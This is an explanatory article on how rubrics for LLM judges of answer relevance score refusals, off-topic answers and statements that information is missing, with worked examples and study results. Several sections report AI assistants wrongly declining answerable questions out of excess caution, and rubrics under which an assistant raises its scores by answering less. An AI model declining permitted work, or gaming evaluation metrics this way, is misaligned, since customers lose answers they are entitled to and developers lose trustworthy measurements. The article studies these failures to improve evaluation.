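# Scoring refusals and off-topic answers separately in rubrics for LLM judges of answer relevance

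## What an answer-relevance judge scores, and the kinds of reply it meets

Answer relevance is the degree to which a reply addresses the question, whether or not the reply is true. Developers of chatbots and other question-answering software usually measure it with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score the output of another model. The judge receives the question, the reply and a rubric, which sets out the criteria and scale for scoring. It returns a number or a verdict, often with a sentence of reasoning.

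*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal of LLM judges by comparing them with older methods. Expert graders understand what they read, but they are expensive and do not always agree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is cheap and consistent but often misses the meaning. An LLM judge can give a score on a scale, answer yes or no, pick the better of two replies or choose from a list. Relevance judges mostly give a score or a yes-or-no answer.

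*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator should be able to check independently and reproducibly. Relevance rubrics in use are short. The one in *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from the monitoring software maker Langfuse, has four rules and a true-or-false verdict. The one in Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025) has seven criteria and a scale from 0 to 3.

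### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most published relevance judges target retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and answers from them. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. Before any question arrives, the software splits the documents into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software may first rewrite it, for example by replacing "it" with what the word refers to earlier in the conversation. The software then computes an embedding for the question, fetches the passages with the closest embeddings and gives the best ones to a language model, which writes the reply.

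*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the early toolkits for evaluating RAG, gives two standard reasons for this arrangement. A language model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and it poorly retains facts that rarely appeared in its training data. Both problems are likely to apply to a small company's refund terms.

### Relevance, groundedness, correctness and completeness

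Suppose a customer asks a software company's support assistant, "What is the refund policy, and does it differ for annual plans?" The question is an example from Langfuse. Suppose also that the company refunds monthly plans within 14 days of payment and annual plans within 30 days, and that its help pages state both periods. The table below lists four properties of a reply and, for each, gives an example reply that has that property but lacks one of the others.

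| Property | What it measures | What a judge needs | A reply that passes this test and fails another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How far the reply addresses the question | Question and reply | "14 days on monthly plans, 60 days on annual plans." It addresses the question, but the second figure is wrong. |
| Groundedness | How far the supplied documents support the claims in the reply | Reply and documents | "We charge monthly plans on the first of the month." A help page supports this, but nobody asked about it. |
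| Correctness | Whether the claims are true | Reply and a reference answer or other trusted source | "You have 14 days on a monthly plan." This is true and leaves out annual plans. |
| Completeness | Whether the reply covers everything it should | Question and reply, or reply and reference answer | "14 days on monthly plans, 45 days on annual plans," taken from last year's help page. It covers both parts with an outdated figure. |

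Groundedness and correctness are easy to confuse, but a reply can have either one without the other. In its guidance on evaluating RAG systems, Microsoft describes a reply that credits Einstein with developing quantum mechanics because the retrieved text mentions both, and classes it as grounded but incorrect. A reply can also be correct but ungrounded, when a model answers from its training and the documents contain nothing on the matter. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured how often this happens by putting 1,000 factual questions to three commercial RAG products, three times each, with a document collection that lacked the answer to 18 of the questions. The products answered those 18 questions in 74 of 162 trials, and 45 of the 74 answers were correct.

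Completeness can mean that the reply deals with every part of the question, which a judge can check from the question alone, or that it contains every fact in a reference answer, which someone must first write. Definitions of relevance usually include the first meaning. Es and colleagues lower the relevance score of an incomplete reply, Snowflake's scale gives higher scores to replies that cover more of the question, and Langfuse fails any reply that leaves out part of the question.

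Some relevance rubrics also score correctness, with less justification. The "Relevance" judge in Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* measures accuracy and completeness as well as relevance. *The RAT* (2026) asks its judge whether an answer is relevant, then tells it to consider whether the answer contains only correct information. Snowflake states that an incorrect answer can still be perfectly relevant, yet its rubric gives 0 to a reply that is "confidently FALSE". A judge that has only the question and the reply can recognise a falsehood only from what its model learned in training, which is very unlikely to include one company's refund periods. Two tools' "relevance" scores for the same reply can measure different things, so anyone comparing them has to read both rubrics first.

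### Why relevance judges run on live traffic

In Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges*, the correctness judge requires a known right answer to compare with the system's response, while the relevance judge requires only the user's request and the response. LangChain, another toolmaker, also distinguishes between comparing a response with a reference answer and comparing it with the input.

Because judging relevance requires no reference answers, a team can measure it on any question customers ask, whereas it can measure correctness only on a prepared test set. Langfuse points out that a plain list of real user questions is a complete dataset for relevance. It suggests judging 5 to 10 percent of live traffic, which it considers enough to show a trend, such as a drop after someone changes the prompt or the search component. The scores arrive after the customer has read the reply, so a team can use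 them for monitoring but not to block bad replies.

Judging relevance from only the question and the reply requires few inputs, but it has two limitations. The score does not establish truth, and the judge cannot see the documents. The second limitation hardly matters for most replies, but it matters a good deal when the reply is a statement that the documents contain no answer.

### Six replies to one question

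The support assistant might send the customer any of these:

- A direct answer: "Yes, it differs. You can get a refund within 14 days of payment on a monthly plan and within 30 days on an annual plan."
- A half answer: "You can get a refund within 14 days of payment on a monthly plan."
- An off-topic answer: "We charge monthly plans on the first of the month. You can change your card under Settings."
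- A refusal: "I'm not able to discuss refunds or other payment matters."
- A true missing-information statement: "The help pages don't cover refunds for annual plans." (Here, suppose that the company never wrote that page.)
- A false missing-information statement: the same sentence, word for word, when the page exists.

An off-topic answer makes a claim about something other than the subject of the question. A refusal is a reply that declines to answer, for example on safety or policy grounds, and a missing-information statement is a reply stating that the information needed to answer is unavailable. "Non-answer" covers both. Real replies often don't fit neatly into these six kinds, so borderline cases need their own rules.

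The research literature uses these words more loosely. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) applies "refusal" to any reply that declines part or all of a request, and divides refusals into "should not" cases, which concern safety, and "cannot" cases, which concern missing knowledge or other limits of the model. *RefusalBench* (2025) also counts declining for lack of information as one category of refusal, used when the search results don't contain the specific fact. Other papers use the word "abstention" instead. Anyone using a "refusal rate" from one of these works needs to check which replies it includes.

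Published tests of relevance judges cover only part of the list. Snowflake tested its judge on HotpotQA, a set of questions with short reference answers. It treated each reference answer as relevant to its own question and shuffled the answers among the questions to create irrelevant ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, almost everything it accepted was a true match, but it also rejected about a third of the true matches. The irrelevant answers in this test were written for different questions, which makes them much easier to spot than a reply about monthly billing. Es and colleagues tested half answers by asking ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner" and having people compare the result with a normal answer, but neither their design nor Snowflake's calls for non-answers.

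### What lies behind an off-topic answer and a non-answer

The off-topic reply about monthly billing comes from a fault in question handling or in retrieval. The rewriting step may have dropped the word "refund", or the search may have fetched the billing page instead of the refund page, and the model then summarised the wrong page accurately. Langfuse describes an answer that is faithful to its documents but irrelevant to the question as the typical product of a weak retriever. When relevance scores are low, Microsoft likewise advises developers to look first at the passages the model received. If better passages existed but the search missed them, the developer examines the embedding model. If the information exists but no usable passage contains it, the developer examines how the software splits documents. If the right passages did reach the model, the prompt needs work.

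None of that helps with a refusal. Language models learn to refuse in the later stages of training, and the company that deploys a model can add restrictions in its instructions. Here the model may have applied an instruction to avoid financial advice to an ordinary question about refunds. If so, the fix is to narrow the instruction. If the request were dangerous, the refusal would be right and need no fix. The wording of a refusal sometimes hints at its cause. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates refusals that appeal to outside rules, such as a provider's guidelines, from those that appeal to ethics, though the stated reason may not be the actual cause.

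When an assistant correctly says that information is missing, the gap is in the documents. The assistant has worked properly, and somebody needs to write the page about annual plans. Barnett and colleagues list missing content as the first of their seven failure points, and count "Sorry, I don't know" as the good outcome. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports how models answered a question about copper horse armor, a *Minecraft* item newer than the documents supplied. One model replied that the context did not contain the answer and named the four kinds of armor that it did list. Another said that the item did not exist, and a third, working without documents, invented a figure.

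One cause of a false missing-information statement is a search that fails to return the relevant passage. Thakur and colleagues found that their default search returned the intended passage for 91.0% of 700 answerable questions. In the other 9%, the model may have had good reason to report that the information was missing. The same failed search can also lead to an off-topic answer if the model answers from the wrong pages instead.

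In the second, the passage reaches the model and the model declines anyway. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) isolated this case by giving models the necessary documents directly, mixed with irrelevant ones. On 54 questions, in Japanese and in English, the share of wrongly declined questions ranged from 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the best of the 15 models at declining when the evidence really was insufficient, which is consistent with excess caution. But models also tended to decline when a large table had been cut into pieces and shuffled, which looks more like a failure to read the table.

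Commercial products can also decline a large share of questions. The three that Do Rosario and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97.0% to 98.0%, but they declined 0.2%, 3.3% and 11.1% of the questions. The product at 11.1% was CustomGPT.ai, the authors' own. It declined about 330 times in 3,000 trials. Only 45 of those trials concerned facts absent from the documents, so it declined nearly 290 questions that the documents could answer. In earlier pilot runs, a third of that product's failures occurred when it declined even though the retrieved passages contained the answer. A developer who saw only a low relevance score might well have spent weeks improving a search that had already found the answer.

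Suppose two assistants each give 80 out of 100 customers a direct answer. Assistant A sends the other 20 an off-topic answer, and Assistant B tells them, truthfully, that the help pages don't cover their question. A judge that fails both kinds of reply gives each assistant 80% relevance, which doesn't show that Assistant A needs a better search and Assistant B needs a new help page. Some rubrics give non-answers the top score, so an assistant can raise its relevance score by answering fewer questions.

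## How a rubric comes to reward a non-answer

A non-answer usually repeats the subject of the question. For example, "The help pages don't cover refunds for annual plans" mentions refunds and annual plans and nothing unrelated, so a judge that checks only whether the reply is on topic has little reason to lower its score. Several published rubrics use roughly that check. Others give non-answers full marks through an explicit rule or through the formula that converts the judge's verdicts into a score.

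### Scales that measure how much of the reply is related

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running language models, includes ready-made judges whose prompts AWS publishes. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* lists the prompts used when that model is the judge. The relevance prompt defines relevance as "how focused the LLM response is on the given question" and has five levels, worth 0 to 4 points. A reply scores 0 if no part of it is relevant and 4 if every piece is. The levels in between mostly describe proportions, such as "roughly half".

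The one-sentence statement that information about annual plans is missing scores 4 on a literal reading of the scale, because all of it concerns the question. A direct answer that ends with a tip about changing a payment card scores 3, because the tip is unrelated.

However, the prompt's second-lowest level also covers replies in which "the relevant information is not a direct answer", and a judge that applies this phrase to the missing-information statement would give it 1. Both readings are defensible, and the prompt provides no rule for choosing between them, so the score depends partly on the judge's own tendencies.

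Microsoft's relevance scale for .NET has no such phrase. In *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.Prompts.cs*, the judge rates "how much of the response is directly related to the request?" from 1 to 5, regardless of whether the response is true. The missing-information statement gets 5. A longer version of the prompt has the judge pick a reason for any lower score: a distant topic, too small or too large a scope, the wrong intent, or "other". In the example of wrong intent, a user asks how to convert a JSON object to a Python dictionary and gets a definition of JSON. That example doesn't cover a reply that understood the request but supplied nothing.

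Microsoft's .NET evaluator has a category for non-answers, but it belongs to the completeness score. The category, "lazy_unopinionated", covers a model that claims not to know how to help and suggests no next step. This division is reasonable, but a team that tracks only relevance would miss the non-answers. The evaluator's file also mistakenly omits "lazy_unopinionated" from the list of values that the judge may record, and it lists another category twice. A judge that keeps to the list has to record the non-answer as "no solution" or "other".

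A scale can omit non-answers. Strands Agents' *Response Relevance Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, gives 0 to a completely unrelated reply, 0.25 to a mostly off-topic one and 0.5 to one that partially addresses the question. A reply such as "I'm not able to discuss refunds or other payment matters" is on topic but doesn't address any part of the question, so the judge must return a score even though none of these descriptions fits.

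### Criteria that check the subject

LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, replaces the scale with two yes-or-no criteria worth one point each. According to its *Answer Relevancy and Context Relevancy Evaluations*, the judge decides whether the reply matches the subject matter of the question and whether it attempts to address the question's "focus or perspective". The software then divides the total by two.

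Any reply that mentions refunds should earn the first point, so the refusal gets at least 0.5 whether or not it contains an answer. The second point depends on how the judge understands "attempt". The judge could count "I checked the help pages, and they don't cover refunds for annual plans" as an attempt, which would raise the refusal's score to 1.0, the same as a direct answer. The off-topic reply about monthly billing could lose both points. These criteria therefore penalize the off-topic answer much more reliably than the non-answer.

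LlamaIndex demonstrates the judge by having GPT-3.5 Turbo score replies to 276 questions about a survey paper. Of these replies, 250 scored 1.0, five scored 0.5 and 21 scored 0, for an average of 0.91. LlamaIndex concludes that the system mostly does fairly well at generating relevant answers. That may be true, but the demonstration doesn't count how many replies were non-answers, and the criteria would allow some non-answers to score 1.0.

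### Rules that exempt non-answers

Bedrock can also evaluate a "knowledge base", its name for a document collection with a RAG system on top. AWS lists the prompts for this on a second page also titled *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*. None of them is for answer relevance, so the closest measure is completeness.

In the version without a reference answer, the judge should penalise a reply that fails to address any part of the question. But under a later rule, if the reply states that the context doesn't contain enough information, the judge should treat it as complete, "regardless of whether that is true or not".

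Under this rule, the true and the false missing-information statements both get 4 out of 4. The half answer, which leaves out annual plans, contains about half of the necessary information and gets 2. An assistant that has only the monthly period would therefore score higher by saying it lacks information than by giving that period. The rule doesn't apply to the refusal, which doesn't mention missing information and probably scores 0. A developer could raise that score to 4 by rewording the refusal as "I don't have enough information about refunds."

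AWS gives no reason for the exception, but a plausible one is that the judge doesn't see the retrieved passages, so it can't check whether the information was missing. If it gave 0 to every statement that the information was missing, it would penalise an assistant for being honest after a failed search, and the assistant would score better by guessing. The exception avoids that problem but protects false statements as well as true ones. A reference answer doesn't fully solve this, because it shows that an answer exists but not that the search delivered it to the assistant.

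The exception also appears only under some settings. AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro* lists the knowledge-base prompts that Bedrock uses when the judge is Nova Micro, an Amazon model. The table shows how the completeness prompts treat a statement that there is not enough information.

| What the team evaluates | Judge | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Claude Opus 4.5 | Complete | Complete |
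| Knowledge base | Nova Micro | No special rule | Complete |
| Model alone | Claude Opus 4.5 | No special rule | No special rule |

Suppose a team evaluates Assistant B, which gives 80 customers a direct answer and tells another 20 that the help pages don't cover their question. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and no reference answers, all 100 replies count as complete, so the assistant scores 100%. The team then switches to Nova Micro, whose prompt assigns the lowest level to a reply that doesn't address the core request, so the 20 non-answers probably get 0 and the average falls to 80%. The main change was in the rule, but the team might conclude that the assistant had become worse or that Nova Micro was a poor judge. If the team then wrote reference answers, the exception for non-answers would return and the score would go back to 100%, even though one would expect reference answers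 to make the judge stricter.

### Similarity to the question

The Ragas toolkit measures relevance by working backwards from the reply. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* describes the procedure. A language model reads the reply and writes several questions that it could be answering, three by default. The software computes an embedding for each generated question and for the customer's real question, then averages the similarities:

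relevance = [cos(g₁, q) + cos(g₂, q) + … + cos(g_N, q)] / N

Here q is the embedding of the real question, g₁ to g_N are the embeddings of the generated questions, and N is the number of generated questions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(g, q) = (g · q) / (‖g‖ ‖q‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. It can in principle fall to −1, but scores usually lie between 0 and 1.

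The reasoning is that a reader could probably reconstruct a question from a reply that addresses it. Ragas gives the example of a question about where France is and what its capital is. From the reply "France is in western Europe", a model might write three questions about location and none about the capital, so the average drops. Even a direct answer doesn't reach 1. Ragas reports a score of 0.917 when the question asks for the date of the first Super Bowl and the reply gives it.

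A reader can also reconstruct the question from many non-answers. Given the reply "I have no information on what the refund policy is or whether it differs for annual plans," a model asked to infer the question would write something very close to what the customer asked. Given the direct answer, which states the two refund periods, it might write "How long do customers have to request a refund on each plan?", which covers the same topic in different words. A score based only on similarity to the customer's question could therefore rank the non-answer above the direct answer.

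Ragas has a check for non-answers that is missing from its own page on the metric. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* documents a reimplementation that follows Ragas's core logic and copies its prompt. If the model labels a reply noncommittal in every one of its generations, the software sets the score to 0.

The check is all or nothing. Suppose the three generated questions have similarities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. If the model flags the reply all three times, the score is 0. If it flags the reply only twice, the score is 0.94, with no deduction.

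The check could also penalize replies that contain an answer. "You probably have 14 days on a monthly plan, but I'm not certain about annual plans" gives the customer a correct figure. If the model classified this reply as noncommittal all three times, it would get 0, the same as a refusal. The off-topic reply about monthly billing is not noncommittal, so it would keep its similarity score and could rank higher. AutoRAG-Research doesn't define the line between a hedged reply and a noncommittal one, so anyone using the metric should test it on hedged answers first.

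### Counting verdicts

Some tools split the reply into statements and judge each one. In DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy*, the score is the number of relevant statements divided by the total, which favours short replies. A reply that says only that information about annual plans is missing contains one statement, so it scores 1/1, or 1.0, if the judge calls that statement relevant. A longer reply with three relevant statements about refunds and an irrelevant one about payment cards scores 3/4, or 0.75. DeepEval warns users that introductions, caveats and tangents lower the score even when the main answer is correct.

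A strict judge may decide that the missing-information statement isn't relevant, in which case the score is 0. An undecided judge causes a different problem, because some tools allow a third verdict and count it generously. DeepEvalEx's *Answer Relevancy Metric* describes a version of DeepEval's metric for the Elixir programming language. For each statement, the judge returns "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know), and the score is:

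(yes + idk) / total

A statement that leaves the judge undecided therefore counts as fully relevant. According to DeepEvalEx, this code is a port from DeepEval, so the original probably uses the same arithmetic, or once did. DeepEval's own page doesn't mention a third verdict in its default method.

Toolkits differ in the value they give an undecided verdict. AX Foundry's *Answer Relevancy* also counts "idk" as 1 by default, but its "penalize_ambiguity" setting changes this to 0. Mastra's *Answer relevancy scorer* gives an "unsure" verdict a weight of 0.3, which users can change. A non-answer made up of one statement that the judge can't decide about therefore gets 1.0 from DeepEvalEx, 0.3 from Mastra by default, and 1.0 or 0 from AX Foundry, depending on the setting.

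A rubric can reward irrelevant padding in the same way. In an example reply about a laptop's features, DeepEvalEx labels the sentence "Our company was founded in 2010" as "idk", so it counts as relevant. AX Foundry labels the same sentence irrelevant in its own laptop example.

In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a developer writing as eyanpen describes asking a RAG system how a 5G network sets up a data session. The search returned only entries from tables of contents, but the system wrote a detailed technical answer. The judge marked all 20 claims "idk" because the passages neither supported nor contradicted them. By default, only a "no" lowers DeepEval's faithfulness score, so the answer got a perfect 1.00.

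This metric checks whether a reply contradicts the retrieved passages, not whether it is relevant, but undecided verdicts raise the score in the same way. DeepEval's option to penalise ambiguous claims would have reduced the score to 0. However, eyanpen also found that the judge sometimes marked a fair summary of the passages "idk" because no passage stated it directly, and the option lowers the scores of such summaries too.

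DeepEval's newer scoring mode has no "idk" verdict, but a non-answer can still pass. A model called Jev rates the reply from 0 to 1 on three questions: whether every statement is relevant to addressing the input (weight 2), whether the reply directly addresses what the input asks for (weight 1), and how much of the reply is relevant (weight 1). If Jev rates the missing-information statement as entirely relevant but not as directly addressing the question, the score is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.75. That is above both DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5 and the 0.7 used in its own example. A stricter reading of "relevant to addressing" would produce a lower score.

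### A score card for an assistant that always declines

Suppose an assistant replies to every question with "There is not enough information to answer this question." A customer asks about refunds, and the help pages contain the full policy. The table gives the likely scores under the Bedrock prompts for evaluating a model alone, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. These are predictions from reading the prompts, not results from running them, so a real judge might give some different scores.

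| Measure | What the prompt provides | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | An evasive reply without any information is faithful by default | 4 of 4 |
| Following instructions | A purely evasive reply counts as "Yes" | 1 of 1 |
| Readability | A purely evasive reply most likely has excellent readability | 4 of 4 |
| Logical coherence | A reply that needs no reasoning and draws no conclusions is coherent by default | 4 of 4 |
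| Professional style and tone | No rule for non-answers, but the sentence would suit a professional setting | 4 of 4 |
| Relevance | Full marks if every piece is relevant, or 1 if the reply is "not a direct answer" | 4 or 1 of 4 |
| Helpfulness | No rule for non-answers, but the judge considers whether the reply solves the task | 0 to 2 of 6 |
| Completeness | The lowest level is for a reply that doesn't address the core request | 0 of 4 |
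| Correctness, with a reference answer | The reply must contain the essential points of the reference answer | 0 of 2 |

The judge also finds no harmfulness or stereotyping, since the assistant's replies contain nothing that could offend. Bedrock has a separate refusal prompt that might flag the reply. The table leaves out the metric for correctness without a reference answer because its prompt has the judge compare the reply with a reference response but doesn't supply one.

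Some of these high scores are harmless on their own. The sentence is readable, so it should score well on readability. The instruction-following score is harder to defend. AWS tells the judge to answer "No" if the reply leaves any explicit request unsatisfied, so the half answer about monthly plans would probably get 0, while the assistant that told the customer nothing gets 1.

Scores that favor an assistant that declines every question also reward a small increase in refusals. Langfuse warns that if refusals count as relevant, the metric rises as the model becomes more cautious. A team that tracks only faithfulness and relevance, a common pair for RAG systems, could see both scores improve while customers get fewer answers.

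The team could detect the problem here from the completeness score, without writing reference answers. But if they connected the same assistant to a Bedrock knowledge base, the exception for missing information would raise that score from 0 to 4. Helpfulness would then be one of the few remaining measures that could reveal the problem, and its prompt has no rule for non-answers.

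## How judges treat refusals by default, and whether instructions override it

The scores predicted for the assistant that always declines assume that the judge applies its rubric literally. A real judge also has tendencies from its training. When a rubric has no level that fits a refusal, as with Strands Agents' scale, those tendencies largely decide the score. They can also conflict with a rule in the rubric. A developer can fix a bad rule by rewriting it, but may have to use a different judge model if the current one ignores a good rule.

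Most of the evidence on these tendencies comes from related tasks, such as choosing the better of two replies or labelling requests as unsafe. It shows which errors a relevance judge might make, but not how much they would affect relevance scores.

### Ethical and technical refusals

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared LLM judges with users on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 pairs of replies from conversations with only one prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs using a standard comparison prompt, which has no rule for refusals.

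In Pasch's scheme, an ethical refusal cites harm, the law or morality, as in "I can't help with that because it may be harmful". A technical refusal cites a limit of the system, such as having no real-time data. A reply that expresses a reservation but still answers counts as a disclaimer. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model that reproduced the labels with 88% accuracy. In the full set, the model labelled 2,655 replies as ethical refusals and 3,202 as technical ones.

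The table gives the share of comparisons that each kind of reply won. The last two rows show how many percentage points lower the win rate was for refusals than for ordinary answers, after Pasch adjusted for the length of both replies and their similarity to the prompt.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, win rate | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusals, win rate | 8% | 31% | 27% |
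| Technical refusals, win rate | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusals, adjusted difference | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusals, adjusted difference | −20 | −20 | −29 |

Both judges rated ethical refusals much more favorably than users did. Technical refusals also had somewhat higher raw win rates with the judges, but the judges declared far fewer ties, which raised the win rates of every kind of reply. After adjusting for this, GPT-4o's win rate for technical refusals was almost identical to users', and Llama's was lower. Both judges ranked ethical refusals above technical ones, the reverse of users' ranking.

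"Favoured" here means "penalised less", since both judges still ranked refusals well below ordinary answers. Pasch suggests that developers train their models to be cautious, so a model acting as judge rates an ethical refusal as good behaviour. This is plausible, but Pasch had no access to the training and doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

It is also unclear how far the result carries over to relevance. A judge comparing two replies might choose a refusal because the other reply helped with something harmful, even if the refusal didn't answer the question. A relevance judge scores a single reply on a narrower question. Pasch's two categories also give no clear prediction for some customer support refusals. For example, "I'm not able to discuss refunds or other payment matters" cites neither harm nor a technical limit.

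### Whether users' votes are the right standard

Pasch avoids saying whether the users or the judges were right. Someone who asks for help with a crime will probably vote against a refusal, and that vote is poor evidence that the assistant should have helped. Companies also have legal duties, and some of their users are children. But a customer who asks about refunds and gets a refusal has good reason to be annoyed, and a judge that rewards the refusal hides a fault.

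Neither LLM judges' preferences nor Arena voters' can establish how relevant an answer is, because a vote also reflects tone, accuracy, usefulness and whether the person got what they wanted. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon, for example, can be the right reply and still leave the question unanswered. People who score replies with the judge's written rubric would be a better comparison than Arena voters.

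### Newer judges

The gap persists in later models, though not evenly. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of replies that people had compared. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the replies in a pair, then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being preferred.

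One such difference was whether a reply fulfilled a harmful or inappropriate request or refused it on safety or ethical grounds. Fulfilling the request helped a reply about six percentage points less with Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people. For requests that were only potentially sensitive, Claude's gap was about four points, and the other two judges were closer to people. These figures look much smaller than Pasch's, but the two studies measured different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the bias has shrunk.

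Judges do not favour every reply that withholds an answer. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured automated replies that pointed to outside resources, although Reddit users rated those replies highly.

### Statements that the information is missing

Pasch's technical refusals resemble statements that information is missing, but they describe the chatbot's own limits, such as having no live data. When an assistant says the help pages don't cover annual plans, it is making a claim about documents, which a judge with access to them can check.

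In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges prefer a refusal only when it is justified. In 250 pairs, the documents contained the answer, and the judge had to prefer a proper answer to a false statement that the information was missing. In another 250, the documents lacked the answer, and the judge had to prefer the true statement that it was missing to an invented answer. They instructed the judge to consider first whether declining was justified. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%.

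OpenAI's o1 scored 96.0% when the question was answerable and 48.4% when it wasn't. The scores were 95.2% and 34.4% for o3-mini, and 64.0% and 52.0% for GPT-4o. Of the 20 models tested as judges, 17 did worse on the unanswerable questions. Some of their failures were verdicts that changed with the order of the replies, so o1's 48.4% doesn't mean that it usually chose the invented answer. Still, the pattern suggests that judges tend to favour replies with concrete content, even when the instructions put valid refusals first. Accuracy on unanswerable questions improved somewhat when Xu and colleagues gave the judge only the criterion about refusals instead of the full list of priorities.

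So judges may underrate missing-information statements by default, the opposite of their error with ethical refusals. A judge scoring only relevance would be right to rank an invented answer higher, because relevance doesn't depend on truth. This preference becomes a problem when a team wants its rubric to protect honest statements and the judge keeps marking them down.

### Refusals that mention the subject

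PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for probing AI systems for safety weaknesses, includes LLM judges that rate the harmfulness of a reply on a graded scale. *Refusal Scorer*, a page in its documentation, reports a different fault in these judges, which tend to give high harmfulness scores to refusals such as "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb". They typically explain that the response mentions building a bomb, so it may be harmful.

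Microsoft gives no figures, so this is a practitioner's observation rather than a measurement. But a relevance judge could make the same mistake about a refusal that mentions refunds, even if it had no bias toward cautious answers. Microsoft's remedy is to detect refusals in a separate call to the model.

### Hedged answers

A reply can contain the right answer and still sound like a non-answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how judges treat such replies by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer" to existing replies without changing the facts. The judges had a reference answer and only had to assess whether the reply was correct.

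GPT-4o's accuracy in judging correct answers written by GPT-4 fell from 92.7% to 73.7% when the answers were hedged. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, so it rejected more than half of the hedged answers, while Llama 3 70B's fell by only three points. Human judges were 87.3% accurate on a sample of plain answers and 87.0% accurate on the hedged versions, although a different group of three people judged each version.

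Hedging was enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% when GPT-4o's replies contained hedges.

These judges were assessing correctness, and a relevance judge might be more lenient. But a rule against non-answers could make the scoring worse, because a judge looking for refusals may score a reply that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" by its opening alone. The reply "You probably have 14 days on a monthly plan, but I'm not certain about annual plans" answers half of the customer's question and should get credit for that half.

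The same study tested a warning on Llama 3 70B by adding this sentence to the prompt: "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." (Epistemic markers are words that express certainty or doubt.) When the judge chose between a hedged correct answer and a plain wrong one, hedging lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points without the warning and 14.2 points with it. On the question-answering task, the loss for correct GPT-4 answers grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict also had mixed results. The loss fell to 7.7 points in the comparisons but rose to 13.6 in question answering.

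The warning was weak because it told the judge to be suspicious of hedges but not how to treat them. An instruction such as "Ignore expressions of doubt when deciding whether the answer is correct" might have worked better.

### Whether judges follow a changed definition

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested a more explicit instruction in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 judges a written definition of unsafe content and had them classify user requests, then changed the definition and checked whether the verdicts changed with it. One new definition counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources.

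The new definitions required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Average accuracy, weighted equally between safe and unsafe requests, fell from 67.2% under the original definition to 57.5% and 54.1% under the two new ones. Removing the definition barely changed accuracy on the original task, which suggests that the judges had mostly been applying standards learned in training.

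The judges could follow strange rules that didn't conflict with their training. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges correctly classified more than 95% of a set of sports and general-knowledge texts. But the same rule also required them to call truly harmful requests safe, and the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of those requests wrong.

Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "safe" from the task and asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead. The judges' response to the changed definitions more than doubled. Under the definition that reversed self-harm and sexual content, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the stricter definition, it rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%, and it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges had to assess replies as well as requests. The neutral prompt also stated the category for each type of content more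 directly, so the new labels may not account for all of the gains.

There is evidence on the other side. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had four smaller judges assess records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then a lenient one. The switch changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, as intended. (The judges also changed some verdicts after rewording that kept the meaning the same, which is a separate problem.)

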